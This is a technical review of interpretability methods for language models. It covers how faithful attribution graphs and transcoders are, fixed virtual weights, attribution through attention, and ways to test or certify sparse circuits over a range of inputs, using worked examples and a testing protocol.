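A local replacement model can match the original on the prompt it was built for and still work differently inside, so Ameisen and colleagues tested how both respond to changes. In one test on 20 prompts, they removed each latent in a graph from the original model and measured how much the latents downstream changed. The measured effects had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence calculated from the graph. In the three graphs they plotted, few pairs of latents had a low calculated influence but a large measured effect, which is the pattern missed edges would produce.

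This is good evidence for the graphs, but only for a limited set of changes. The interventions kept attention patterns frozen, which excluded any effect that works by changing them. The researchers also divided each effect by the target's original activation, which leaves out latents that were off and would have switched on. They point out that direct edges pass the test almost automatically, because with attention frozen, the effect of one latent's output on another's input is a fixed linear calculation. The test is mainly informative about indirect effects, where changing latent A changes B, which in turn changes C.

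A second experiment compared the whole local replacement model with the original, again with attention frozen in both. One layer after a perturbation, the resulting changes in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalized squared error of about 0.4, where a prediction of no change would score 1. Even with the best possible length, a prediction with a cosine of 0.8 would have an error of 0.36, so nearly all the error at this distance is in the direction. The discrepancies compound further downstream, and the predicted size of the change becomes very inaccurate. The researchers suspect that the cause is the frozen normalization divisors, which would respond to the perturbation in the original model.

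Their case studies are more vivid but coarser. When Claude 3.5 Haiku computes 36 + 59, its graph has one path for the last digit and others for the approximate size of the sum. Suppressing the latents for a number ending in 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98. The tens digit stayed the same, and the last digit became 8, as it would for 9 + 9. By the same reasoning, suppressing the latents for a number ending in 9 should have produced 92, since 6 + 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91.

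In these studies the researchers usually changed groups of latents together and chose the range of layers that produced the largest effect. They often had to push latents to negative multiples of their original values because setting them to zero had too little effect. A successful intervention is evidence that a path exists, but it is much weaker evidence that the edge strengths are right or that the graph contains every important path.

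### Weights that hold for every input

An attribution graph describes one prompt, but transcoders also provide weights that do not depend on the prompt. Dunefsky and colleagues show that the direct contribution of a transcoder latent to one in a later layer, on the same token, is

contribution = z · (d · e′)

where z is the earlier latent's activation, d is its decoder vector and e′ is the later latent's encoder vector. Only z depends on the input. With SAEs on either side of an MLP, the slope between two latents changes with the input as well, so no such fixed weight exists.

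Dunefsky and colleagues explain the advantage with an example. Patching on one input might show that a latent for Polish surnames activates a later latent, but not whether a latent for English surnames does the same on other inputs, or whether the Polish latent sometimes fires without any effect. The dot products give a weight for every earlier latent, including those that are off on that input.

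A dot product of zero is much stronger evidence than a slope of zero, because it rules out direct influence whatever the input. But it rules this out only in the transcoder, and Shabalin and Piotrowski found that a transcoder's slopes can differ greatly from those of the layer it imitates. Indirect influence also remains possible. Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024) built similar graphs for GPT-2 Small in *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*, and note that only one-step effects are linear, since every latent along a longer path can switch off.

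The effect of a fixed edge also depends on what else is active. Ge and colleagues traced a latent that fires inside square brackets. Inside a nested pair, the contribution from a latent for opening brackets equaled 103 percent of the traced latent's activation. After the inner pair closed, that contribution equaled 314 percent of the activation, and negative contributions, mostly from a latent for closing brackets, cancelled the excess.

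For a cross-layer transcoder, the fixed weight between two latents, which Ameisen and colleagues call a virtual weight, is the dot product of the target's encoder vector with the sum of the source's decoder vectors for the layers in between. Millions of latents share the same residual stream, so nearly every pair has a nonzero weight, and many pairs with large weights are never active on the same text. The researchers call this interference. In a sample of 1,000 latents and about 150 million tokens, even among the largest one-in-a-million positive weights, many were between latents that were never active together. Some of those pairs might occur together on rarer text, but the list of weights alone greatly overstates how many connections the model uses.

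One solution is to restrict the inputs. The researchers took the 10,000 prompts for adding two numbers from 0 to 99 and kept only the latents active on at least 10 of those prompts. Most of the remaining edges made sense. For example, latents for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 feed latents for sums ending in 5.

The other solution is to weight each connection by how often the two latents are active together:

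TWERA = V · E[a_s · a_t] / E[a_t]

V is the virtual weight, E is an average over many tokens, and the name stands for target-weighted expected residual attribution. The fraction is the source's average activation while the target is on, with more weight on tokens where the target is strong. Three made-up sources for the same target show how it works:

| Source | Virtual weight | Source's average while the target is on | TWERA |
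|---|---|---|---|
| Never active at the same time, for unrelated reasons | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Often active at the same time | 0.2 | 3 | 0.6 |
| Always switches the target off | −5 | 0 | 0 |

The weighting removes the first connection, which is interference, but it also removes the third, whose source completely controls the target. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that the method handles inhibition badly. They also found that many connections with tiny virtual weights ranked high, so the result depends heavily on co-activation and not only on the model's weights. A sparse graph made this way can omit strong inhibitory edges because they keep their targets inactive.

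### Influence through attention

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The attribution graph has a direct edge from the earlier word "Sally" to the output. The graph doesn't show why the model attended to that word, which is the interesting part. Ameisen and colleagues found that freezing attention made their graphs essentially useless on many prompts.

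Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended the graphs to cover this. Before the softmax, an attention score is a product of the vector at the position that is reading (the query side) and the vector at the position it reads from (the key side). If each vector is a sum of latents, the score is a sum over pairs:

score = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ · aⱼ · (vᵢᵀ · W_QK · vⱼ) + terms for biases and errors

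The index i runs over the query-side latents, j runs over the key-side latents, v is a latent's direction, and W_QK is the head's weight matrix. Ge and colleagues had used the same decomposition in GPT-2 Small. The decomposition has no linearization error, but with 100 active latents on each side it has 10,000 terms for every head and pair of positions.

In the "Aunt Sally" example, large terms came from latents for the name of an aunt or uncle. When Kamath and colleagues suppressed these latents on the key side, in roughly 3 to 10 percent of the heads, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and offered generic names for aunts. They needed fewer than half as many heads when they froze the attention patterns of all the other heads, which suggests that those heads normally compensate. A test with frozen attention would not detect this compensation.

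Another example shows a dependence that frozen attention hides. Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. In both cases the latents that lead to the answer receive strong input from the word "banana", but different attention heads carry it. The colour affects the answer by determining which heads attend to "banana". Kamath and colleagues replaced a latent for yellow with one for red on the query side of these heads, and the answer flipped from "Yes" to "No". An attribution graph with frozen attention has no edge for this influence.

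The decomposition explains attention scores, but attention weights also depend on competition between positions. Kamath and colleagues have no automatic way to find the competing positions that matter. To find out which heads carry each edge, they replaced the transcoders with SAEs on the residual stream and computed slopes between neighbouring layers. These slopes pass through the original MLPs, which reintroduces linearization error.

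### Latents that are off

Attribution graphs also leave out inactive latents by default, even when their inactivity explains the output. Ameisen and colleagues found latents in Haiku that promote declining to answer. When a question is about a familiar person, such as Michael Jordan, other latents suppress these, so the model answers. A graph of that prompt doesn't show the suppressed latents.

The researchers found them by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin" and including every latent that was active on either. This works when someone already suspects what might have been different. For other cases, they suggest looking for inactive latents that would switch on if a single other latent were removed.

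### When a sparsity penalty removes a step

A sparse transcoder graph can also leave out an intermediate step that the model really takes. An experiment on a toy network with hand-set weights demonstrates this for cross-layer transcoders. The network computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where each input is 1 or −1 and XOR is true when its two inputs differ. The first layer has four neurons:

e = ReLU(a − b − 1), f = ReLU(b − a − 1), g = ReLU(c − d − 1), h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

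The second layer has one neuron, i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1), which is 1 when both XORs are true and 0 otherwise.

The experimenters trained a cross-layer transcoder on all 16 possible inputs. It reproduced both layers perfectly without using any latents in the second layer. Its first-layer latents detected combinations of inputs and wrote the final answer directly, like a lookup table. Ordinary transcoders, one per layer, recovered the second step.

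The sparsity penalty in the training objective explains the shortcut. It grows with the length of a latent's concatenated decoder vectors. If one latent writes a vector of length 1 to each of two layers, the concatenated vector has length √2, or about 1.41. Two latents that each write a vector of length 1 to one layer have a total length of 2. The penalty is therefore smaller when an early latent writes to both layers than when a second latent takes its input from the first and writes to the later layer.

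The lookup table predicts the right output for all 16 inputs, which is enough for someone who only wants those outputs. It fails to predict the effects of interventions inside the network. Setting e, f, g and h to zero changes i from 1 to 0 in the real network, but the transcoder's graph has no edge from those neurons to i, so it predicts no change.

In real language models the evidence is indirect, because nobody knows the true circuit. The experimenters trained both kinds of transcoder on GPT-2 Small. The cross-layer version often had more than three times as many active latents in the first layer as in later ones, while the ordinary version had similar numbers throughout. In Gemma 2 2B, almost all contributions in the cross-layer graphs came from the first two layers, while in the ordinary graphs they built up steadily across layers. The two Gemma transcoders came from different projects,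 so other differences in training may have contributed to this result.

Ameisen and colleagues prefer cross-layer transcoders partly because these shorten the paths in the graph. When the model completes "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the average path from input to output has 2.3 steps with a cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with ordinary ones. Much of the reduction comes from merging chains of latents that repeat the same information. But with ordinary transcoders they also saw latents for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforce each other over several layers, which the cross-layer graph does not show. If the model really works that way, they say, the shorter graph is unfaithful to it.

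### Transcoders with few connections

All the graphs above become sparse through pruning or a choice of range. *Sparsely-connected Cross-layer Transcoders* describes an attempt to train a replacement model that has few connections from the start. It places a cross-layer transcoder and an SAE for attention outputs at each layer of Pythia-70m. A learned mask sets most of the virtual weights between latents to exactly zero. The mask is the same for every token, so the sparse graph is fixed, whereas Jacobian SAEs may use different edges on each token.

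During a forward pass, each latent receives contributions only from the earlier latents that the mask connects to it. This leaves no long tail of small effects, so nobody has to choose a cutoff afterwards. Because the mask is learned, it can in principle remove interference and keep inhibitory connections, which TWERA cannot do. Training also runs the same latents on the original model's activations and penalizes differences between the two runs, to discourage the sparse version from learning mechanisms that the original model doesn't use.

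The sparse graph leaves out two parts of the computation. The replacement takes its attention patterns and normalization divisors from the original model, so it doesn't explain them. Every latent also receives a direct, unmasked contribution from the token's vector before the first layer, so the current token's identity can influence any latent without being counted as a connection.

Reconstruction error fell as the number of connections rose, but it stayed high throughout. Even with no connections removed, the error was higher than for ordinary dictionaries, because each layer works from the slightly wrong outputs of the layers before it. Many latents also never activated, which wastes capacity. So did many in the ordinary dictionaries used for comparison, so the sparse connections are probably not the main cause of the inactive latents. These early results do not settle whether Pythia-70m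 has an accurate description with few connections.

The surviving connections were often understandable but still numerous. One latent that fires on capitalized words after "of" had 169 incoming connections, most of them from latents that fire on "of" in different contexts. If the dictionary had a single latent for "of", one connection could have replaced most of these, so the number of connections depends on both the network and how finely the dictionary divides its concepts.

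## Checking sparsity over a range of inputs

A fixed sparse graph has to hold throughout a stated range of inputs, so researchers who claim to have found one need evidence from inputs they didn't use to draw it. Averaging slopes over many inputs is the check that takes the least compute. Changing several input variables at once takes more runs but can expose interactions between them. Interval methods can prove that an edge is absent, but their bounds are often too loose to do so.

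One small function shows how these checks differ:

y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), with x₁ and x₂ between 0 and 1

At (0, 0), both slopes are zero. Raising either input to 1 while the other stays at 0 leaves y at 0, so varying one input at a time from this point also fails to reveal either edge. Raising both inputs to 1 gives y = 1.

### Averaging squared slopes

The ReLU is on in half of the unit square, where both slopes are 1. A researcher who computes the slopes at ten random points will find both edges unless all ten points fall in the other half, which has a probability of about 1 in 1,000.

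Squaring the slopes before averaging keeps positive and negative ones from cancelling. This mean squared slope comes from global sensitivity analysis, a field that studies which inputs of a simulation drive its output. Sobol' and Kucherenko linked it to the output's variance in 2009. Roustant, Barthe and Iooss (2016), in *Poincaré inequalities on intervals*, give the link for independent inputs as

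Sᵢ ≤ C · νᵢ / D

Here νᵢ is the mean squared slope in input xᵢ, D is the variance of the output, and Sᵢ is the total share of that variance due to xᵢ, including its interactions with other inputs. The constant C depends only on the distribution of xᵢ. For a uniform input on [0, 1], it is 1/π², or about 0.10.

The bound follows from a Poincaré inequality, which limits how much a function with small slopes can vary. With x₂ fixed, y is a function of x₁ alone, and its variance is at most C times its mean squared slope. Averaging both sides of this inequality over x₂ and dividing by D gives the bound.

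In the example, ν₁ is 0.5 and D is 1/18, so the bound is 9/π², or 0.91. The true share is 0.60, with 0.40 from x₁ alone and 0.20 from its interaction with x₂. So the average shows an edge that the slope at (0, 0) misses, and it also includes the interaction.

A small bound proves that the input's share is small, but a large bound doesn't show that the share is large, because the share can be far below the bound. For y = sin(2πx) with x uniform on [0, 1], the bound is 4, although no share can exceed 1. For the sum of two independent standard normal inputs, each input's bound equals its share, 0.5.

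Weighting the squared slopes can tighten the bound. *On one dimensional weighted Poincare inequalities for Global Sensitivity Analysis* (2024) proves a version of the bound in which the weight depends on the input's value and C depends on the weight. With the weight x(1 − x), C is 1/2 for a uniform input on [0, 1], and the bound in the example falls from 0.91 to 0.75.

Even an exact share of variance can hide a large but rare effect. Roustant and colleagues suggest 5 percent as a possible cutoff for dismissing an input. Consider

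y = x₃ + 10 · ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1.9)

with all three inputs uniform on [0, 1]. The ReLU is on for only 0.5 percent of inputs, and the total share of x₁ is about 1 percent, so this cutoff would dismiss it. Yet when x₂ = 1, moving x₁ from 0 to 1 raises y by 1, as much as moving x₃ across its whole range. Someone who studies a model's typical behaviour might accept this, but someone looking for rare failures should not.

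### Latents that switch on and off

SAE latents violate the assumptions behind the bound in several ways. For example, a TopK latent is either zero or at least as large as the cutoff, so its range has a gap. Roustant and colleagues point out that no Poincaré inequality can hold for an input with a gap in its range, because a function can change inside the gap and be flat everywhere else.

For example, suppose that a latent x is 0 on most tokens and between 1 and 2 on the rest, and that two neurons compute

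y = ReLU(x − 0.2) − ReLU(x − 0.8)

The output y is 0 when the latent x is off and 0.6 when it is on. The slope is zero at every value the latent takes, so the mean squared slope is zero however much text the researcher uses, even though x completely determines y. Sweeping x from 0 to 2 shows that y depends on x. The sweep passes through values that never occur in practice, but the change in output from 0 to 0.6 is real.

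Jumps in the output cause a similar failure. If y is 0 below a threshold and 1 above it, the slope is zero everywhere except at the threshold, where it is undefined. The bound covers only functions whose changes can be recovered by integrating their slopes. This excludes functions with jumps, such as TopK and JumpReLU encoders.

The latents are also not independent, since one TopK latent often switches on as another switches off. Mean squared slopes are still useful for ranking edges, but for such latents they don't guarantee a bound on the share of variance.

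### Averages over data in the Local Interaction Basis

Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024), in *The Local Interaction Basis*, used averages of this kind to look for directions that interact sparsely. At each layer, they collected the Jacobians to the next layer at many data points, stacked them into one tall matrix, and took its singular vectors as the new basis. A direction's squared singular value, divided by the number of data points, is its mean squared slope summed over the next layer's features. They dropped directions for which this was close to zero, since these barely affect the next layer on the sampled data.

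To measure an edge between two of the remaining directions, they calculated its integrated gradients at each data point and took the root mean square over the data. They evaluated the slope only at the data point, rather than along the whole path from zero. This shortcut is exact for ReLU layers because they treated each bias as a weight from an extra input equal to 1. The path scales this input along with the others, so each ReLU stays either on or off along the whole path and the slope is constant.

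In a ReLU layer, the path therefore adds no coverage beyond the data. In the example, each edge is 0 at (0, 0) but 0.5 when averaged over the unit square. If both inputs were always below 0.4 in the data, both edges would still be 0.

Bushnaq and colleagues tested the resulting graphs by cutting the weakest edges all at once and rerunning the model. In small image classifiers, 25 edges between each pair of layers were enough to stay within 0.1 percentage points of the original accuracy of only about 47 percent.

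Results on language models were weak. In GPT-2 small, the researchers could cut 80 to 95 percent of the edges before the loss rose by 0.1, which they call a relatively large increase. Principal component analysis, a standard method that ignores the next layer, allowed almost as many cuts. The remaining graphs were also dense. With 768 directions on each side of a layer, keeping 5 percent of the possible edges leaves about 29,000.

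Computing the Jacobians for GPT-2 small took about 24 GPU-hours on 512,000 tokens. Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that the method failed because it allows no more features than a layer has dimensions, and language models may represent many more. The failure is therefore evidence against this kind of basis, not against sparse computation in general.

### Changing several inputs at once

Averaged slopes cover more inputs, but each slope still describes an infinitesimal change. Changing inputs together by a finite amount tests the effect of a finite change directly. In the example, one run with both inputs at 1 shows that y depends on at least one of them. Comparing this run with the earlier ones, in which one input was at 1 and the other at 0, shows that y depends on both.

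Choosing which changes to make is difficult because 32 active latents form 496 pairs, and 1,024 attention heads form 523,776. Zhang and Wang note that the number of Hessian-vector products needed to measure the curvature between all pairs of components grows with the square of the number of components. Curvature would not help at (0, 0) anyway, because the ReLU is flat around that point, so all its second derivatives there are zero.

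Random joint changes avoid listing the pairs, but they can easily miss interactions among many inputs. Extend the example to n inputs, with y = ReLU(x₁ + … + xₙ − (n − 1)), so that y is positive only when all the inputs are close to 1. The chance that one random test makes y positive is:

| Number of inputs | Each input uniform on [0, 1] | Each input set to 0 or 1 by a coin toss |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 2 | 1 in 4 |
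| 3 | 1 in 6 | 1 in 8 |
| 5 | 1 in 120 | 1 in 32 |
| 10 | 1 in 3,628,800 | 1 in 1,024 |

Setting latents to extreme values is much better at finding large interactions, but it may produce combinations that never occur in text. Copying the values of a whole group of latents from another token avoids this problem within the group, but those values may still be unlikely to occur alongside the latents left unchanged.

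### Random probes of the Jacobian

Changing randomly chosen inputs together can also reduce the computation needed to measure local sparsity. Shrestha, Timilsina and colleagues (2026), in *Domain Transfer Becomes Identifiable via a Single Alignment*, needed a sparse Jacobian for networks that translate images from one style to another, but calculating the full matrix took too much computation. Instead, they nudged S randomly chosen inputs at once and measured how the outputs changed.

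Suppose that the Jacobian has D inputs and D outputs and that each output has nonzero slopes in at most T inputs. Count the outputs that respond to a probe, multiply by D/S and average over many probes. Shrestha and colleagues prove that the result never exceeds the true number of nonzero slopes, and that it is at least this fraction of it:

1 − (S − 1)(T − 1) / (2(D − 1))

With D = 10,000, S = 10 and T = 20, the fraction is over 99 percent. The estimate falls short because an output that depends on two of the nudged inputs counts only once. In the two-input example, nudging both inputs at (0.9, 0.9), where both slopes are 1, gives an estimate of 1 instead of 2. The error always makes the Jacobian look sparser than it is, and it grows as the Jacobian becomes denser.

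Each probe takes one extra forward pass, so the method suits functions without a convenient formula for the Jacobian, such as whole transformer blocks. But the guarantee applies only to the slopes at one input. At (0, 0), every small enough probe returns zero. Larger steps could reveal the missing edges, but the result would no longer estimate the number of nonzero slopes.

### Bounding the effects of missed components

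For attribution patching, Kramár and colleagues patch random groups of components together to bound the effects of components that the gradient estimates may have missed. Patching every component separately is infeasible in large models. On a prompt of 1,024 tokens, Chinchilla 70B has 2.7 billion neurons, counting each neuron once per token position.

They first set aside the components with the largest estimates, which they can patch one by one. Then they repeatedly draw a random subset of all the components, including each with probability p, patch the whole subset and record the change in the output. For each component, they subtract the average change in the runs that left it out from the average in the runs that included it. Every run gives some information about every component.

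The bound comes from a statistical test on these differences. The test checks whether any of the components with smaller estimates could have an effect of a given size, and the bound is the smallest size it can rule out at a chosen confidence level, such as 99 percent. Kramár and colleagues applied this test to components outside the top 1,024 and found that more runs tightened the bound. They needed far fewer runs per prompt when averaging over many prompts than when testing a single prompt.

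This bound covers the components that a sparse graph leaves out. However, it assumes that the effect of patching a subset of components is close to the sum of their separate effects, and that the measured effects are roughly normally distributed. A component that matters only in rare combinations could violate both assumptions.

The example shows how an interaction affects the estimate. Both inputs start at 0, and patching an input sets it to 1. When the patched subset includes x₁, the output changes only if the subset also includes x₂, so the average change is p. When the subset leaves x₁ out, the output never changes. The estimated effect of x₁ is therefore p, although patching x₁ alone has no effect. This is an error if we want the effects of single patches, and a small p keeps it small. But the nonzero estimate also shows that y depends on x₁, and a larger p makes this dependence easier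 to detect.

### Masking parts of the weights

Parameter decomposition makes joint changes to a network's weights instead of its activations. It aims to write the weights as a sum of components, only a few of which are needed for each input. If a researcher can remove all the components that carry an edge without changing the output, the edge does not matter on that input.

The first version, in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025), estimated each component's importance from a gradient, because computing it exactly would have required a separate run for every combination of removed components. It then ran the network with only the top-ranked components and trained these to reproduce the original output. Two further losses made the components add up to the original weights and kept each one simple.

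The method worked well on toy networks with known mechanisms. One network stores 40 features in 10 dimensions, and the components matched the true directions with an average cosine similarity of 0.996, though they were about 6 percent too short. Another network computes 100 functions with 50 neurons, and the method found a component for each function. In a version that split these neurons between two layers, more components mixed two functions.

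Braun and colleagues also removed a random half of the 100-function network's components at once, either sparing or removing the ones responsible for the active inputs. Removing unrelated components usually changed the output only slightly, while removing the responsible ones caused large errors. Some components partly served a second function, and removing those caused errors whenever that function was in use.

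The method needed careful tuning. Braun and colleagues suspected that this was partly because it used gradients, which become unreliable when a softmax is saturated. The same problem occurs with the earlier OR-like function, y = 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂), when the components are its two weights. At (1, 1), the gradient for each weight is zero, so a gradient ranking gives no basis for keeping either one, although removing both would change the output from 1 to 0.

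*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) replaced the gradient ranking with random masks, which multiply each component by a number between 0 and 1. In the OR-like function, with masks m₁ and m₂ on the two weights, the output at (1, 1) is the smaller of 1 and m₁ + m₂, so half of all uniformly random pairs of masks lower it. Training searches for the smallest set of components that must stay unmasked to preserve the output when the rest are randomly masked.

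That smallest set may leave out weights that can affect the output. Keeping either weight of the OR-like function is enough, so the method can label the other unnecessary. The paper acknowledges that its definition of importance differs from causal dependence and that networks may compensate when a component is removed.

The method can also detect dense computation. In toy networks with two and three MLP layers, it found groups of 50 and 51 output-side subcomponents that were active for every input feature. The paper interprets each group as one large component.

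*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), published in October, continues this approach. A separate network assigns each subcomponent a causal importance g between 0 and 1 at each token position, and the mask is

mask = g + (1 − g) · r

where r can be anything from 0 to 1. A subcomponent with importance 1 stays fully in place. One with importance 0 may take any value from fully present to fully removed, and the output should stay the same throughout. This is a much stronger requirement than a zero slope, because it covers partial removals and combinations of removals.

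Masks alone do not widen the range of inputs, though. At (0, 0) in the main example, both weights multiply zero, so no mask can change the output. The edges appear only on inputs where x₁ + x₂ exceeds 1. The odds in the table above also apply to random masks. If each of ten components can produce the output alone, and the output changes only when all ten masks fall below 0.1, independent uniform masks will change it about once in ten billion draws.

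### Proving absence over a region

Interval arithmetic replaces sampling with a calculation that covers every input in a region. It starts with the lowest and highest value of each input and works out the range of everything computed from them. In the example:

| Range of both inputs | Range of x₁ + x₂ − 1 | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.4 | −1 to −0.2 | ReLU always off, both edges absent |
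| 0 to 1 | −1 to 1 | Undecided |
| 0.6 to 1 | 0.2 to 1 | ReLU always on, both edges present |

The first row proves that changing one or both inputs by any amount within that region cannot affect y. The second row shows only that the ReLU might switch on, so it does not prove that the edges are present.

Algorithms such as RecurJac extend this idea to every entry of a network's Jacobian. If the slope of y in x₁ is zero throughout a box, x₁ has no effect on y there, because the effect of changing x₁ is the sum of the slopes along the way. If the slope never exceeds 0.01 in size, moving x₁ by 5 within the box changes y by at most 0.05. For SAE latents, the proof must also show that no output latent crosses the TopK cutoff in the box, because crossing it can cause a jump that the slopes don't include.

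The bounds can be very loose because interval arithmetic ignores relations between quantities. Suppose two neurons both output x, with x between 0 and 1. Their difference is always 0, but interval arithmetic only bounds it between −1 and 1. A later unit that applies a ReLU to the difference minus 0.5 is always off, but these bounds are too loose to prove it.

The problem gets worse in wider layers. For example, a slope between two latents might depend on 2,048 ReLU neurons, half of which add 0.0001 to it when on and half of which subtract 0.0001. If the intervals cannot determine which neurons are on, the slope could be anywhere between about −0.1 and 0.1. On an input that switches on a random half of the neurons, most of the terms cancel, and the slope is typically around 0.002 in size. A researcher using a cutoff of 0.01 would therefore find no edge on nearly every input, but could not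 use the intervals to prove that there is no edge anywhere in the range.

Splitting the region gives tighter bounds. If we cut the unit square into four equal squares, the calculation shows that the ReLU is off in the square nearest (0, 0) and on in the square nearest (1, 1). But halving the range of each of 32 latents produces about 4.3 billion pieces.

### Certifying whole circuits

A proof about each edge separately may demand more than a researcher needs. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, instead prove that a circuit as a whole agrees with its network. They keep the circuit, fix everything else at constant values and require that

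‖f_C(z) − f_G(z)‖ ≤ δ for every input z in the region

where f_G is the full network, f_C is the circuit and δ is the tolerance. To check this, they join the network and the circuit into one larger network with shared inputs. A verifier, a program that proves properties of networks, then looks for an input on which the two outputs differ by more than δ.

For the ReLU example with inputs from 0 to 0.4, a circuit with no edges that always outputs 0 passes even with δ = 0. With inputs from 0 to 0.6, the ReLU's largest output is 0.2, so the empty circuit passes only if δ is at least 0.2. With inputs from 0 to 1, δ would have to be at least 1. A certificate of sparsity therefore means little unless it states the input region and the tolerance δ.

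Under a second guarantee, the parts outside the circuit vary instead of being held constant. The circuit's output must stay close to the original output on a set of reference inputs, whatever values the removed parts take within their possible range. If the reference inputs are poorly chosen, a circuit can pass even though its graph lacks a real edge. Suppose the circuit keeps only x₁ and the only reference input is (0, 0). Varying x₂ from 0 to 1 never changes y, so the circuit passes. A circuit that keeps only x₂ also passes. Adding (1, 0) as a reference input rules out the first circuit, because raising x₂ to 1 now gives y = 1. Adding (0, 1) rules out the second circuit in the same way.

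Loose bounds do less harm here than in gradient methods. The search starts with the full network and removes a component only if the verifier can prove that the smaller circuit still agrees with the original. If loose bounds make the proof fail, the component stays, so the circuit ends up larger than necessary but does not wrongly lose an edge.

The number of proofs depends on how small the circuit has to be. For a network with 1,000 components, a binary search takes on the order of 10 proofs, but it guarantees only that the circuit contains at least one component that cannot be removed. Guaranteeing that no single component can be removed can take up to about a million proofs. Even then, the circuit may still work with two components removed at once. Hadad and colleagues give an example built from XOR, in which a three-component circuit fails if any one component is removed but still works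 if a particular pair is removed.

They ran their experiments with α-β-CROWN, a leading verifier, on vision models that are standard in verification research. Their circuits had much stronger guarantees than circuits found by sampling, which could break under even infinitesimal changes to the input. Choosing the region is harder for language models. A small ball around a token's vector may contain no other token's vector, so the certificate might not cover any other prompt.

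The similarly named method of Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, proves something different. It certifies that a circuit would stay the same if someone added, removed or replaced a few examples in the dataset used to find it. The method deletes examples at random, runs an existing circuit-finding algorithm on what remains and repeats this many times. If more than a share τ of the runs include a component, it is certified as in the circuit, and if more than τ exclude it, it is certified as out. Otherwise the method abstains. The decisions hold, with high confidence, for up to r edits to the dataset, where

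r = log(1.5 − τ) / log(p), rounded down

and p is the probability of deleting each example. With τ = 0.95 and p = 0.9, the guarantee covers 5 edits, and each run uses only about a tenth of the data.

Anani and colleagues tested the method on ResNet and ViT image models and on GPT-2 Small. In GPT-2 Small, the certified circuits had up to 80 percent fewer edges than ordinary ones and were at least as accurate. Part of this reduction comes from leaving out components on which the method abstains, even though abstaining is not evidence that a component has no effect.

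A certificate of this kind also repeats the errors of the underlying algorithm. In the main example, suppose every input in the dataset is close to (0, 0) and the algorithm uses slopes. Every run excludes both edges, so the method certifies both as excluded. This result is stable but wrong for any range that includes (1, 1). Hadad and colleagues' guarantee would reveal the mistake if its region included (1, 1).

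### A protocol for claims about a range

No practical test covers every combination of latents in a language model. The following steps combine the checks that need less compute. Interval bounds can supplement these checks wherever the bounds are tight enough.

1. State the range before measuring anything. This means specifying the texts, the latents that may vary, the values they may take and whether inactive latents may switch on. It also means choosing the smallest effect that counts, preferably as a change in the model's predictions, so that rescaling a latent cannot change the result.

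2. Record slopes on many inputs from that range. Keep the mean squared slope for each pair of latents and the number of tokens on which both were active, since an average over three tokens is weak evidence.

3. Sweep single latents between the ends of their ranges, including zero. Include latents that are off at the starting point, on both the input and the output side, because slopes at observed values cannot show what happens in the gap between off and on.

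4. Change latents jointly. Use groups copied from other tokens as well as extreme settings, and in gated layers vary a latent that feeds the gate together with one that feeds the other branch. Cutting all the supposedly absent edges at once will also show whether many small effects add up.

5. Repeat the tests on inputs that played no part in choosing the edges. If the graph is supposed to hold for all English text, these should include unusual text, such as code or lists, and not only more samples from the same source.

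6. Report the missed edges. Test a random sample of the edges that the graph leaves out, not just those with the largest slopes, and give the share of all large effects that the graph misses along with the largest missed effect. If none of 300 randomly chosen absent edges has a large effect under the tested changes, then with 95 percent confidence at most about 1 percent of absent edges do. In a graph that leaves out a million edges, that would still allow about 10,000 missed ones.
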